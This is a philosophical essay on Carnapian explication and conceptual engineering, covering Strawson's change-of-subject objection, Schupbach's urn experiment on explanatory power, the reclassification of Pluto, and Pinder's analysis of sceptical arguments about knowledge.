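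As Schroeder and Preston point out, Strawson deserves part of the credit here. The comparison requires a description of how people use the ordinary concept, but not a complete one. To check Good's argument, we need to know only one fact about what people count as evidence. Strawson had already accepted that constructed concepts can be useful as models to compare with ordinary ones, and Maher uses them this way in his arguments.

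### Being faithful and saying something new

In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) describe a similar difficulty, although they are much more favourable to explication. A formal account has to be faithful to its subject, or it is about something else. It should also reveal something new, or there is little point in having it. They call the tension between these demands the paradox of adequate formalization. In Carnap's terms, it is a conflict between similarity and fruitfulness. They argue that an exact concept is fruitful because it does not quite match the old one, so a philosopher who wants fruitfulness should want some mismatch.

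Dutilh Novaes and Reck relate this to an older puzzle about philosophical analysis, which C. H. Langford discussed in 1942. It seems that a correct analysis must be identical with the concept it analyses and so cannot tell us anything new, while an informative one must differ from the concept and so cannot be correct. Carnap knew of Langford's discussion, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck read his account of explication as a reply, in which he replaced the demand for identity with a demand for similarity. They think this removes the crudest form of the puzzle but not all of it, because without some similarity nobody could say what an explicatum is an explicatum *of*.

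One of their examples shows how making a concept more exact can narrow its scope. In ancient Greece, people in public debates argued by deduction, by analogy and from examples. Aristotle defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows of necessity from what the speaker has laid down, which left out the other two kinds. He then built a formal system that was more exact and narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises and a conclusion in forms such as "All A are B" and "Some A are not B". A student who finds that an argument is valid in the final system learns that it is a good deduction, but he learns nothing about whether an argument from analogy is a good one by finding that the system excludes it.

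Dutilh Novaes and Reck use simple statistical formulas for making predictions as a case where the gain is easy to measure. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies of such formulas in 1954. In a typical study, 14 trained counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They could also see school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The economist Orley Ashenfelter used three facts about the weather to forecast the later prices of Bordeaux wines. His forecasts were much more accurate than those based on the prices of the young wines, which depend largely on expert tasters.

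Dutilh Novaes and Reck explain such results by saying that a mechanical rule stops people from reasoning in their usual way. A doctor who has just diagnosed one patient with a disease is more likely to diagnose the next patient with it too. Radiologists who judge the same chest X-ray normal or abnormal on different days contradict themselves in 20% of cases, whereas a formula gives the same answer every time. An exact definition may help philosophers in a similar way, by forcing them to follow an argument to a conclusion they would otherwise have dismissed. For example, even Hempel, who knew the subject as well as anyone, believed the restricted version of Nicod's claim.

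These formulas do not resolve the paradox, though, because their predictions could be checked against outcomes, an advantage that philosophers' definitions lack. Ashenfelter could wait for the wine to mature and see what people paid for it. The counsellors and the formula were predicting the same grades, so at the end of the year everyone could find out which had done better. No such result will show whether a definition of confirmation was right about the person with no background evidence. The formulas also did not need to resemble the experts' reasoning, whereas Maher's inference from other cases depends on resemblance.

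Dutilh Novaes and Reck resisted a reviewer's suggestion to speak of trade-offs instead of a paradox, because similarity remains essential even when fruitfulness comes first. But "trade-off" seems the better word for arguments like Maher's. Similarity and fruitfulness would be impossible to achieve together only if the exact concept had to match the ordinary one in every respect. A map of an underground railway shows the stations in the right order but distorts the distances between them. The distortion helps passengers see where to change trains, but they would be unwise to use the map to decide whether to walk. Similarly, anyone who relies on an exact concept needs to know which features of the ordinary one it preserves.

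### Measuring likeness with two urns

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach tried to find out by experiment how closely an exact concept matches an ordinary one. His case was explanatory power, or how well a hypothesis explains a fact. Schupbach and Sprenger (2014), in *Explanatory Power and Explanatory Justice*, describe their work on this concept as a straightforward attempt at explication in Carnap's sense. They first clarified what they meant, which was that a hypothesis explains a fact powerfully to the extent that it makes the fact less surprising. They then laid down conditions that an exact measure should satisfy and proved that these lead to a single formula:

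E = [P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)] / [P(h|e) + P(h|not-e)]

Here P(h|e) is the probability of the hypothesis h given that the fact e is true, and P(h|not-e) is its probability given that e is false. The value lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if h makes e more expected, negative if h makes e less expected, and 0 if h makes no difference. Schupbach and Sprenger admitted that one of their conditions had no clear intuitive support, so they had reason to look for another kind of evidence.

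Schupbach (2010) reports the experiment in *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*. He interviewed 26 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh one at a time. He showed each student two urns, urn A with 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B with 15 black and 25 white. He chose an urn by coin toss, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it without replacement. After each draw, the student marked how well "urn A was chosen" explained all the results so far, on a line running from an extremely poor explanation to an extremely good one, and did the same for urn B. The student also wrote down how probable each urn now was. The marks gave Schupbach 520 judgements of explanatory power to compare with the values of E and several rival measures.

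If the first ball is black, we can work out E for urn A as follows.

1. Each urn has a probability of 1/2 at the start. The chance of black is 3/4 from urn A and 3/8 from urn B.
2. Urn A is twice as likely as urn B to yield a black ball, so given a black ball, the probability of urn A is 2/3.
3. The chance of white is 1/4 from urn A and 5/8 from urn B. Given a white ball, the probability of urn A would be 2/7.
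4. So E = (2/3 − 2/7) / (2/3 + 2/7) = 0.4.

For the same ball, urn B has a value of about −0.36. On this measure, urn A is a moderately good explanation of the black ball and urn B is a moderately poor one.

Schupbach converted the students' marks to numbers between −1 and 1, then subtracted each measure's value from each mark to get what he called residuals. The table shows his results for E and four alternatives, using the probabilities the students themselves had written down. The last column, derived from his figures, gives the typical size of an error, regardless of direction.

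| Measure | Mean residual | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | −0.015 | 0.335 | 0.34 |
| Karl Popper's measure | 0.077 | 0.352 | 0.36 |
| P(e given h) − P(e) | −0.098 | 0.497 | 0.51 |
| David Glass's measure, rescaled | 0.749 | 0.551 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the hypothesis, rescaled | −0.095 | 0.313 | 0.33 |

The mean residual for E was the closest to zero, and the only one whose difference from zero could be due to chance. Schupbach concluded that E comes significantly closer to people's judgements than any of its rivals. The experiment clearly counts against Glass's measure, which treats explanatory power as how well the hypothesis and the fact cohere.

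It supports E less clearly than Schupbach's conclusion suggests. A mean residual near zero means only that the marks were not too high or too low on average, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. A typical error of 0.34 is about a sixth of the whole line. The last row of the table does slightly better, so a student's mark was at least as close to how *probable* she thought the urn was as to the value of E. When Schupbach used the true probabilities instead of the students' estimates, E did much better than the probability of the hypothesis, but Popper's measure had a slightly smaller typical error than E.

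Schupbach considered whether the students had confused explanatory power with probability. He concluded that they had not, because they rated explanatory power 0.095 lower on average than the corresponding probability. But people may mark an unfamiliar line more cautiously than they write down percentages. He also treated the 520 judgements as independent in his statistical tests, although each student supplied 20, so the differences between the measures look more certain than they are.

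An experiment of this kind can still provide the evidence that Maher's inference from other cases needs. It can show how well two concepts correspond and where they differ, so we don't have to rely on a philosopher's opinion that they correspond well. Urns make this easy because everyone can see the chances. That also makes them very different from the cases that puzzle people, where nobody agrees on the chances or even on what would count as an explanation.

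### When two exact concepts disagree

A dispute over E shows how much can depend on a case outside the experiment. Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori proposed a rival measure in 2012. They agreed with Schupbach and Sprenger that a hypothesis has explanatory power if it makes a fact less surprising, but disagreed about what happens when someone adds irrelevant facts to the one that needs explaining.

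Suppose a coin lands tails ten times in a row. The hypothesis that the coin is fair explains this very poorly. Now add to the ten tails a long list of unrelated facts about rolls of dice. Crupi and Tentori held that the hypothesis explains the longer list exactly as badly as it explained the ten tails. Otherwise, they argued, anyone could make a poor explanation look less poor by adding irrelevant facts. On the measure E, the explanation does become less poor. Schupbach and Sprenger defended this result by arguing that a hypothesis explains a fact badly to the extent that it would explain the opposite well. Both sides accept that irrelevant facts make good explanations less good, so Schupbach and Sprenger concluded that such facts should also make bad explanations less bad. They thought that with a thousand facts about dice on the list, the explanatory power of the hypothesis should be close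 to 0, and they claimed that E gives this result.

The formula does not support this. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides. Given ten tails, the probability that it is fair is 1/1025. Given any other result, it is 1. So E is (1/1025 − 1) / (1/1025 + 1), or about −0.998. Adding facts about dice leaves the first probability at 1/1025, because they have nothing to do with the coin. It lowers the second towards 1/2, because a long list of facts is likely to be false somewhere whether or not the coin is fair. E therefore rises, but it never gets above −0.996, however many facts we add.

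So Schupbach and Sprenger were right that E goes up but wrong that it comes close to 0, and if their judgement about the thousand dice reflects the ordinary concept, it counts against their own measure. Anyone can discover this from the exact definition with a few lines of arithmetic, which would be impossible if they had offered only the informal idea of making a fact less surprising. But we can't learn from the arithmetic whether their judgement about the dice is the ordinary one. Someone would have to ask people about the coin and the dice, where the two measures differ, because good agreement about black and white balls does not answer that question.

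## Whether the subject can stay the same when the concept changes

Maher and Schupbach used exact concepts to learn about ordinary ones, which they left unchanged. Other philosophers want to change ordinary concepts that they consider defective, which they call conceptual engineering. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, names Carnap and Quine as early practitioners. Her recent examples include Sally Haslanger's revised concepts of race and gender, and Kevin Scharp's proposal to replace the concept of truth, which he considers inconsistent because of sentences such as "This sentence is false". Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) is central to the debate, wrote in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* (2020) that he had never seen interest in a philosophical topic grow with such "explosive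 intensity".

Strawson's objection came back with the new project. Sundell (2020) states it generally in *Changing the Subject*: if I ask about the Fs and you tell me something about the Gs, you haven't answered me. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) note that although Strawson was writing about Carnap, the worry applies to any proposal to give an existing word a new meaning. The review of *Fixing Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of two philosophers, one who proposes that we use "true" only for what our society lets us get away with saying, and another who says there is no such thing as truth. If the first has merely attached an old word to something else, it is hard to see how the two really differ.

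This general objection covers more cases than Strawson's but is easier to answer. A philosopher can answer it by showing that the subject has not changed or that the change does no harm, whereas Strawson also wanted a diagnosis of what had misled the person with the puzzle. Belleri says that she is setting Strawson's own objection aside, so we have to ask separately whether her reply and the others help answer it.

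### What happened to Pluto

The 2006 definition of "planet" is a good test because everyone agrees on the facts. In the 1990s, as Belleri recounts, astronomers began to find that Pluto belonged to the Kuiper Belt, a region with many other bodies of the same chemical composition. The astronomer Steven Soter wrote that if Pluto was a planet, there was no physical basis for excluding Eris, dozens of other large round bodies in the belt, or Ceres, the largest asteroid. He thought the word would then be useless for classification.

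One can turn Soter's point into a puzzle of the kind that interested Strawson.

1. Pluto is a planet.
2. Eris and dozens of other bodies resemble Pluto in every way that matters.
3. If one of several bodies that are so alike is a planet, they all are.
4. So there are dozens of planets.

Someone who learned at school that there are nine planets may find each step reasonable and still think the conclusion absurd. The International Astronomical Union's definition blocks the argument at the first step, since Pluto has not cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. The definition also settled how to classify Eris and whatever astronomers might find next, which was what they wanted to know.

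Suppose that in 2005 a girl asks whether Pluto is a planet, using the word in the same sense as her schoolbook. The correct answer is yes. A year later, her teacher tells her that Pluto is not a planet. If he tells her nothing else, she learns how astronomers will now use the word. If he explains why they changed the definition, she also learns that Pluto shares its region with many similar bodies, but he could have told her this before astronomers voted on the change. She would be wrong to conclude that her schoolbook had contained a mistake about Pluto.

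The definition doesn't explain why the argument for dozens of planets had seemed sound, either. Plausibly, it seemed sound because people used "planet" both to name nine familiar bodies and to mean a kind of body. For decades this made no difference, because astronomers knew of nothing else like Pluto. The argument's first step is true if "planet" names the familiar nine, and its third is true if the word means a kind. A philosopher could have given this explanation in 2005 without defining anything.

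A follower of Kripke and Putnam might say that the subject never changed, because "planet" always stood for whatever kind of thing Jupiter, Mars and the rest really are, and astronomers discovered that Pluto is not of that kind. But Jupiter and Mars belong to more than one kind. Pluto belongs with them among the round bodies that orbit the Sun, but not among the bodies that have cleared their neighbourhoods. It is hard to find anything in earlier usage that picked out the second kind, and astronomers settled on it by a vote.

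### Topics and what people say

Cappelen's main reply is that a topic is coarser than a meaning, so a word's extension and intension can both change while people go on discussing the same topic. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the condition that determines what it would apply to in any possible situation. Cappelen's evidence is the way people report one another's remarks. Belleri reconstructs the argument roughly as follows, with two speakers we can call Ana and Ben.

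1. Ana is comparing tennis players and Ben is comparing celebrities. Each of them says "Serena is strong".
2. A person needs more strength to count as strong among tennis players, so the word has a different extension in each conversation.
3. Someone else can still correctly report that Ana and Ben both said that Serena is strong.
4. If so, they said the same thing, and if they said the same thing, they had the same topic.
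5. So two people can have the same topic even though their words differ in extension.

Nobody revises a concept in this example. "Strong" arguably has one standing rule, that a person must be strong for a member of the group under discussion, and only the group varies. "Planet" supports Cappelen's case better, because the rule itself changed. Textbook writers in 1990 and in 2010 both wrote that Jupiter is the largest planet, and nobody would hesitate to report that they said the same thing. Huetter-Almerigi (2024), in *Do you value topic continuity*, thinks that the notion of a topic helps us understand how people cooperate through language even though they don't always mean the same thing by the same words.

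Belleri objects that we can usually describe two such speakers as not having said the same thing. She imagines a journalist investigating whether guards tortured a prisoner. United Nations officials define torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. Lawyers at the US Department of Justice define it as inflicting pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. The prisoner suffered organ failure, so both groups report that the guards tortured him. The journalist can write that the two groups agree, but she can also write that they do not really say the same thing, because if his organs had not failed, the officials would still have called it torture and the lawyers would have denied it.

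The two textbooks raise the same difficulty about Pluto, since the 1990 author writes that it is a planet and the 2010 author writes that it is not. We could report that they disagree about Pluto, or that they agree about everything in the sky and use the word "planet" differently, and neither report is clearly wrong. So people's reports support Cappelen best when the change of definition doesn't affect the answer, but it does in the case the girl asked about.

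Belleri acknowledges that Cappelen expects disputes over whether two concepts share a topic. She concludes that if someone can always dispute whether they do, appealing to topics will not settle particular cases. This seems right, but it also counts against critics who rely on ordinary judgements to show that an engineer has changed the topic, because those judgements are equally unstable evidence.

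Sundell's criticism is more damaging. He thinks that Cappelen answers a critic who relies on ordinary judgements about who said the same thing, but not one who states the objection in theoretical terms. The second critic might grant that both textbook authors are talking about planets, as people normally use that phrase, but point out that one sentence is true if Pluto has a certain property and the other is true if Pluto lacks a different property. The girl asked about the first property and her teacher told her about the second. Evidence about how people report remarks does not bear on this claim, which is not about reports.

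Even if Cappelen is right about topics, he has not yet addressed Strawson's kind of problem. A philosopher might persuade the man in the armchair that a new definition is still about knowledge, but that would not give the man a reason to reject any step of the argument about dreams. Keeping the same topic ensures only that the philosopher's diagnosis, if there is one, will be about the right thing.

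### Concepts that keep their function

Prinzing (2018) argues in *The Revisionist's Rubric* that a concept survives any change that preserves its function: "Preserve a concept's function, and you preserve the concept itself". If the concept survives, the subject stays the same. Quine had also asked what an expression was needed for, but he accepted that explication eliminates the old expression, whereas Prinzing holds that the old concept remains.

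Haslanger defends a similar view with the example of *family*. As Belleri reports her argument, people now count more kinds of households as families than they did decades ago, but they still use the concept to keep track of how people organise domestic life, including intimacy, raising children and passing on property. Haslanger concludes that one concept has evolved. If she is right, someone who uses the concept as people did in 2019 could answer a question that someone asked about families in 1952.

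This gives the astronomers a stronger defence of their decision on Pluto than Cappelen's. If the purpose of "planet" is to sort the bodies around the Sun into scientifically useful kinds, then according to Soter, a definition that included Pluto, Eris and dozens of others would have stopped the word from serving that purpose. On this view, the astronomers preserved the concept's function by excluding Pluto. They can tell the girl that she asked whether Pluto belongs with the bodies that astronomers need to group together, and that it does not.

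But someone has to say what the function is and how finely to describe it. Belleri points out that in 1952 the rules of domestic life in Western countries centred on marriage between a man and a woman. One can therefore say that *family* has always served to keep track of domestic life, or that it once did so under one set of rules and now does so under another. She finds nothing in the way people speak or in their laws that shows which description is correct. The function of "planet" might likewise be to classify bodies for science, or to give everyone a short list of the main worlds that orbit the Sun. The girl may have cared only about the list, and in that case the astronomers improved the concept for a purpose that was not hers.

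Some concepts also have several functions that conflict. Valtonen (2026), in *Conceptual Engineering*, discusses Prinzing's example of marriage, a concept people use to keep track of a legal status, to uphold a religious sacrament and to mark out a special kind of exclusive romantic relationship. According to Valtonen, Prinzing accepts that if no revision can serve all of a concept's functions, we have to replace or eliminate the concept. Valtonen concludes from this that the appeal to functions fails in much the same cases as the appeal to meanings, since people who argue over marriage usually disagree about what it is for.

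Disputes of this kind are hard to settle partly because the participants start from very different accounts, as Haslanger (2019) complains in *How Not to Change the Subject*. They disagree, for example, about what makes a concept the same concept. Valtonen follows the philosophers Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, who hold that it is the concept's origin. In the twelfth century, "meat" covered anything edible. On Valtonen's view, people who thought then that onions are meat had the same thought that someone could have today, but it was true then and is false now. By the same reasoning, "Pluto is a planet" expressed the same thought in 2005 and 2007, and that thought went from true to false although nothing happened to Pluto.

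Valtonen's account does keep the concept the same. But if a thought can change from true to false because of a vote, a person who asks whether it is true also needs to know which content the concept had at the time. The girl's question and her teacher's answer involve the same concept on this account, but the answer could still mislead her.

Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, starts from the opposite assumption. If concepts are ways of thinking about things, then changing a concept means replacing it. This seems to conflict with keeping the same subject, but he regards the conflict as only apparent. Two different concepts can share a subject. Ancient astronomers had one concept for the bright body in the morning sky and another for the bright body in the evening sky, and both were concepts of Venus. But the old and new concepts of a planet are not related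 like this, because Pluto falls under only the old one.

Philosophers can get closer to a diagnosis by looking at a concept's functions than by looking at its topic. Anyone who lists what people used "planet" for will probably notice that naming the familiar nine and classifying bodies are separate uses, which explains the argument about dozens of planets. This explanation would be just as good if Prinzing decided that the astronomers had introduced a new concept after all, because it does not depend on whether the old concept survived.

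### Accepting a new question

Other philosophers do not mind changing the subject. Jennifer Nado, in *Conceptual engineering, truth, and efficacy* (2019), suggests that if our concepts are defective, our questions may be too. Her example is an early chemist who believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, and who wondered why some of them gained mass as a result. It was better to change that question than to keep looking for an answer. Nado makes the same point about eliminativists, philosophers who deny that beliefs and desires exist and want to use concepts from brain science instead. For them, she writes, "changing the subject is the goal," so she thinks it would be perverse to agree that nobody has beliefs and then complain that the new concepts are not concepts of belief.

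Nado recognises that there must be some limit on which concepts can replace others. Otherwise a philosopher could define having free will as being a molecule of water, and so easily prove that free will exists. The definition is clear, but it doesn't address what anyone was asking about free will. Nado quotes a related complaint from the philosopher Frank Jackson. He says that if he used "belief" for any state that makes people say things like "I believe that snow is white", no eliminativist could threaten beliefs in that sense, but he would have turned an interesting debate into an easy exercise. Nado therefore requires the new concept to serve a function of the old one. Like Prinzing, she relies on functions, but she needs them only to show that one concept is a worthy successor to another.

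The phlogiston case supports this reply best, because the new theory also cleared up the old question. Metals gain mass when they burn because they take up oxygen. Wood leaves only a little ash because most of what it turns into escapes as gas, which is why people thought burning things give something off. A chemist who learns this knows why his question had no answer and why it had seemed a good one. But he learns it from a theory of combustion and would not have learned it from the definition of oxygen, just as no one learns from the definition of a planet what was wrong with the argument about Eris.

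Belleri's version of the reply depends on what people expect when they begin an inquiry. In a *semantically conservative* inquiry, nobody may change the meanings of the key words. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs and a biologist counting the fish in a lake both want answers that use "fish" as people now use it. In a *semantically progressive* inquiry, people are willing to change meanings from the start. Belleri thinks the astronomers were conducting a progressive inquiry when they met in 2006 and asked what a planet is, since they did not want to hear the old definition. She argues that the shared aim of answering the initial question holds such an inquiry together, so it can continue even if its subject changes.

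Belleri admits that the objection is sound against someone who changes a meaning during a conservative inquiry, because the answer is then irrelevant to what people asked. The girl's question was part of such an inquiry. Her teacher would be wrong to present the astronomers' decision as a correction of her schoolbook, though the astronomers did nothing wrong in making it.

It is less clear when an initial question survives a change in the meaning of its own words. In Belleri's main example, a philosopher named Erika asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, roughly the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She first takes free will to be the ability to do otherwise, then redefines it as being the sole source of one's actions and concludes that the two are compatible. Belleri suggests that the question stays the same because Erika has not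 changed the notions of compatibility and determinism. But Nado's joke definition of free will as being a molecule of water doesn't change those notions either, and it also makes free will compatible with determinism, so keeping them fixed does not seem to be enough. Belleri says that some changes go too far and that we have to judge case by case. Judging the case of free will requires knowing what people wanted the concept for, which brings back the disputes over functions.

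A critic may also say that Erika had no right to treat the inquiry as progressive. Belleri replies that philosophers usually have good reason to suspect the concepts they revise, so the critic has to show that there is no reason to revise them. This is the wrong thing to ask of the critic, because even if Erika has excellent reasons to revise the concept of free will, a prisoner who asks whether he could have done otherwise has not agreed to the revision.

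People can avoid much of this trouble by following Belleri's advice to say openly when they are willing to change a meaning, and to state the change in their answer. The teacher would then say that Pluto is not a planet now that astronomers require a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood. The girl can see from this that her schoolbook was right in the old sense. The teacher's explanation serves the same purpose as Strawson's extra-systematic remarks.

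The same advice helps the man in the armchair less. If a philosopher tells him openly that "know" no longer requires him to rule out that he is dreaming, he won't mistake this for an answer to his own question, but he still won't have one.

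## How the verdict depends on the question being asked

The man in the armchair wants to know what is wrong with an argument. A new definition of knowledge that is useless to him may be what someone with a different question needs. Pinder therefore thinks that whether explication changes the subject depends on what a philosopher is trying to find out, which concept she proposes, and whether she goes on using the old one. He works through the possibilities for scepticism, the view that people know far less about the world than they suppose.

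### Full and partial explication

Pinder calls an explication *full* if the explicatum (the exact concept) replaces the explicandum (the inexact one) in the relevant theory. It is *partial* if the theorist introduces the explicatum without replacing the explicandum, and may go on using both. For example, a physicist who has defined temperature, but still finds it convenient to use the old concept *warmer* when theorising about pressure and volume, has explicated that concept only partially. Even after a full explication, she can use *warmer* outside her theory, such as when comparing the potatoes and the carrots at dinner.

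Pinder does not expect philosophers to divide into supporters of one kind of explication or the other. The old concept of a planet left astronomers unable to classify Eris, so they had a reason to drop that concept. A theorist who has no such reason may explicate a concept either way.

The charge of changing the subject applies only to full explication. It does not apply to Maher's arguments from an exact concept to the ordinary one, because their conclusions are about the ordinary concept, and a philosopher has to keep that concept to state them. Pinder considers the objection that the philosopher may have already replaced the ordinary concept throughout her theory and brought it back only for the argument. He replies that she is still using both concepts in the argument, so her explication is partial for that purpose, whatever she does elsewhere.

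Pinder also argues that Strawson was wrong to call explication merely ancillary, because a proof about an exact concept is an essential part of an argument from likeness, and nobody can prove anything about the concept before introducing it. This shows only that the exact concept is essential to one way of solving a puzzle. To show that it was essential to solving the puzzle at all, a philosopher would have to show that no equally good argument was available without it. Schroeder and Preston's dilemma for Maher casts doubt on whether anyone could show this, but they published it in 2019 without discussing Pinder's paper, which had appeared online in November 2017. Pinder is more cautious in summarizing his results than in his argument, and says only that partial explication is "possibly essential".

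### One argument and three questions

The man reasoned that he did not know he was awake, because a dream could match his present experience, and so did not know he was sitting in his armchair. A philosopher might study this argument to find out why our concept of knowledge produces the puzzle, which is what Strawson wanted. She might instead want to know what knowledge itself is, and treat the argument as a sign that people don't yet understand knowledge. Or she might want the best way to classify the states people can be in with respect to the facts, such as believing, knowing and guessing.

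Pinder tries out three explicata of knowledge, stated roughly here. On a *contextualist* account, a person knows something if they can rule out the possibilities of error that matter in the conversation at hand, so the standard is higher in a seminar on dreams than at breakfast. On a *reliabilist* account, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they formed the belief in a way that usually leads to true beliefs. *Tacit knowledge*, a concept from psychology, is information stored in some part of the mind, such as the visual system or whatever part handles grammar, and it can be false.

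The table gives Pinder's verdicts.

| Explicatum | Why the concept produces the puzzle | What knowledge itself is | How to classify the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualist, in place of the old concept | Possibly essential | Ancillary, or open to the charge | Possibly essential |
| Reliabilist, in place of the old concept | Changes the subject | Ancillary, or open to the charge | Possibly essential |
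| Tacit knowledge, in place of the old concept | Changes the subject | Ancillary, or open to the charge | Possibly essential |
| Any of these, alongside the old concept | Possibly essential | Possibly essential | Possibly essential |

### Why the concept produces the puzzle

Pinder holds that replacing a concept changes the subject here if the puzzle no longer arises for the new one. To test this, a philosopher restates the puzzle's argument using the new concept. If she can restate it naturally, and can see why each step might seem sound and the conclusion unacceptable, the puzzle still arises. Pinder admits that this takes judgement in each case.

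Pinder thinks the puzzle does arise for the contextualist concept. At breakfast, the man need only rule out ordinary mistakes, so he knows that he is in his armchair. When he starts to think about dreams, the possibility that he is dreaming matters, and he can't rule it out. Pinder suggests that each step of the argument is correct in some natural context, but that the whole argument is not correct in any single context. The man goes wrong because he doesn't notice that the standard has changed.

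This is not quite right for the best-known contextualist accounts, those of Keith DeRose and David Lewis, which Pinder cites. If the man keeps to the strict standard throughout, the argument is sound, and he doesn't know that he is awake or that he is in his armchair. His mistake is to think that the argument's conclusion contradicts what he would say in everyday life. But this is still the kind of diagnosis Strawson allowed, because it shows that the conclusion is acceptable and explains why it seemed unacceptable. Pinder does not claim that contextualism solves the problem of scepticism as philosophers usually understand it. A sceptic may well reply that he was only interested in the strict standard.

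It is also unclear how much the new concept contributes to the diagnosis. Contextualists usually offer their theory as a description of how people already use the word "know". If they are right, the diagnosis comes from describing an ordinary concept, as Strawson recommended, and a philosopher has no need to replace it. If they are wrong, and people do not shift between standards, the new concept produces a similar puzzle for a different reason, and the diagnosis does not apply to the man. Either way, the philosopher needs evidence about the ordinary concept and must keep using that concept to present the evidence. By Pinder's reasoning about arguments from likeness, this makes the philosopher's explication partial. So it is doubtful that a full explication could solve a puzzle of this kind, although Pinder's table allows for one. The contextualist definition can still be useful because it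 makes the standards explicit, which lets the philosopher check which standard each step of the argument requires.

Pinder assumes that the puzzle does not arise for the reliabilist concept. The man formed his belief by looking at a nearby piece of furniture in good light, and people who do that are seldom wrong. The fact that a dream could match his experience doesn't make his eyesight less reliable. But the assumption holds only if the philosopher describes the man's way of forming beliefs in the right terms. If she describes it as "believing that things are as they seem", his dreams count as errors. Suppose he is awake for sixteen hours a day, dreams vividly for two, and forms beliefs at the same rate throughout. About one in nine of these beliefs is then false, and whether he knows where he is sitting may depend on how reliable a method must be to produce knowledge. The reliabilist definition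 is not exact until she has settled both that threshold and how to describe the method.

Suppose she settles them so that he does know. If she then replaces the ordinary concept, he gets a verdict without an explanation, and Pinder agrees with Strawson that this changes the subject. If she keeps both concepts, she can argue from their similarity. Both concepts imply that a woman who guesses the time correctly does not know it, and that a woman who reads it from a good clock does. If they agree in enough other cases, they probably agree about the man too. Pinder says that if such an argument succeeded, the explication would have played an essential role in solving the puzzle. But the argument would show only that the man knows he is in his armchair, which he already believed.

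She would still need to explain why he seemed not to know, and the reliabilist concept can help her. Whether he formed his belief reliably depends on his eyes, the light and whether he is awake, and he may be unable to prove any of this from his chair. The reliabilist definition makes it easy to see that he can know something without being able to prove that he knows it. Perhaps people confuse knowing with being able to prove that one knows when they reflect on their ordinary concept, and so conclude that the man doesn't know he is awake because he can't prove it. This would be a real diagnosis if it is true of the ordinary concept.

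Tacit knowledge is the clearest case of changing the subject. The man's visual system stores information about the armchair whether or not he could tell his experience from a dream, so the puzzle does not arise. But such information can be false. A man who mistakes a painted door on a stage for a real one has, in this sense, tacit knowledge that there is a door in front of him. Pinder thinks that replacing a puzzling concept with one designed for science typically changes the subject, though he is not sure that it always does. He adds that Strawson had real opponents, because on some readings Carnap and Quine both proposed to solve philosophical problems in this way. Using tacit knowledge alongside the ordinary concept avoids changing the subject, but the argument from likeness would be weak, because ordinary knowledge, unlike tacit knowledge, cannot be false.

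A philosopher can also leave "know" alone and make another concept in the argument more exact, such as *sensory experience*. Pinder assumes that the puzzle would survive this. He concludes that she would not have changed the subject, but that her explicatum would be ancillary, helping people understand the problem rather than solving it. His assumption can be challenged, because some philosophers hold that seeing an armchair and dreaming of one are different kinds of experience, even if the dreamer can't tell them apart. If she defines experience their way, the man's present experience is not compatible with his dreaming, so the argument fails. She would need to justify that definition, but it would do more than clarify the problem.

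### What knowledge itself is

A philosopher who follows Kripke and Putnam is interested in whatever the word "knowledge" refers to in the world, perhaps a kind of mental state. Pinder sees no objection in principle to her giving a partial explication, since she can still use the ordinary word to pick out the state she is investigating. But if she replaces the ordinary concept, people can accuse her of changing the subject unless she gives good evidence that the new concept refers to the same thing.

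Chemists could give such evidence for "water" and "H₂O" by analysing samples of what people called water in rivers and wells. Philosophers can collect samples of knowledge too, such as a woman's knowledge of her own address. But the reliabilist definition and its rivals agree about most of the clear samples, because philosophers designed them to, so samples alone won't show which definition, if any, describes the state that the word "knowledge" picks out. The word may not even pick out a single state. People used "jade" for two different minerals long before anyone could tell them apart, and a definition that mentions only one of them doesn't cover everything they called jade.

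A new concept can serve the same purposes as the old one without answering questions about the things the old one describes. Pinder takes an example from Brun, in which a philosopher replaces the concept of a proposition (roughly, what a sentence expresses) with that of a set of possible worlds (the possible situations in which the sentence would be true). She can do this even if she thinks that no proposition is a set. The sets may serve all the purposes of her theory, as Quine required of his ordered pairs, but she won't learn from them what propositions are.

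Pinder adds that a philosopher may need some independent grasp of knowledge to show that the new concept still refers to it, and that the replacement is then ancillary. The case of water suggests that the replacement is ancillary but the new concept is not. People could identify samples of water without any theory of what it was, and needing to do so did not make the concept of H₂O less important. But chemists used both concepts to discover that water is H₂O, and they would have learned nothing more about water by then giving up the old one.

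### How to classify states of belief and knowledge

Some philosophers want a principled classification of states, and have no special interest in the word "knowledge" or the state it picks out. Pinder describes how they might arrive at one. A philosopher starts with a rough list, such as belief, justified belief and knowledge. She then looks at how people form these states, revise them in light of new information, and act as a result. She may find that the list needs changing.

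For her, the argument about dreams is a technical difficulty. Philosophers call a state *factive* if people can be in it only when the relevant claim is true. Knowing is factive, because nobody knows that the door is locked unless it is locked, but believing is not. The dream argument suggests that for any factive state concerning a person's surroundings, the person could fail to be in that state while everything seemed just the same to them. The philosopher can accept that people cannot always tell which state they are in, and add a category for what they can tell, such as that they seem to see an armchair.

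Each of the three explicata might belong in her classification. The concept of tacit knowledge suits an English speaker who says "a big red car" and never "a red big car", but who usually can't state the rule he is following. The reliabilist concept applies to the man who can see his armchair. The contextualist concept may help explain why a witness who said at home that she knew who the thief was becomes less willing to say so when a lawyer asks whether the thief could have had a twin. We can compare rival classifications by how well they explain what people do. Pinder thinks nobody can decide in advance whether the best one will include the ordinary concept of knowledge, a more exact version of it, or neither.

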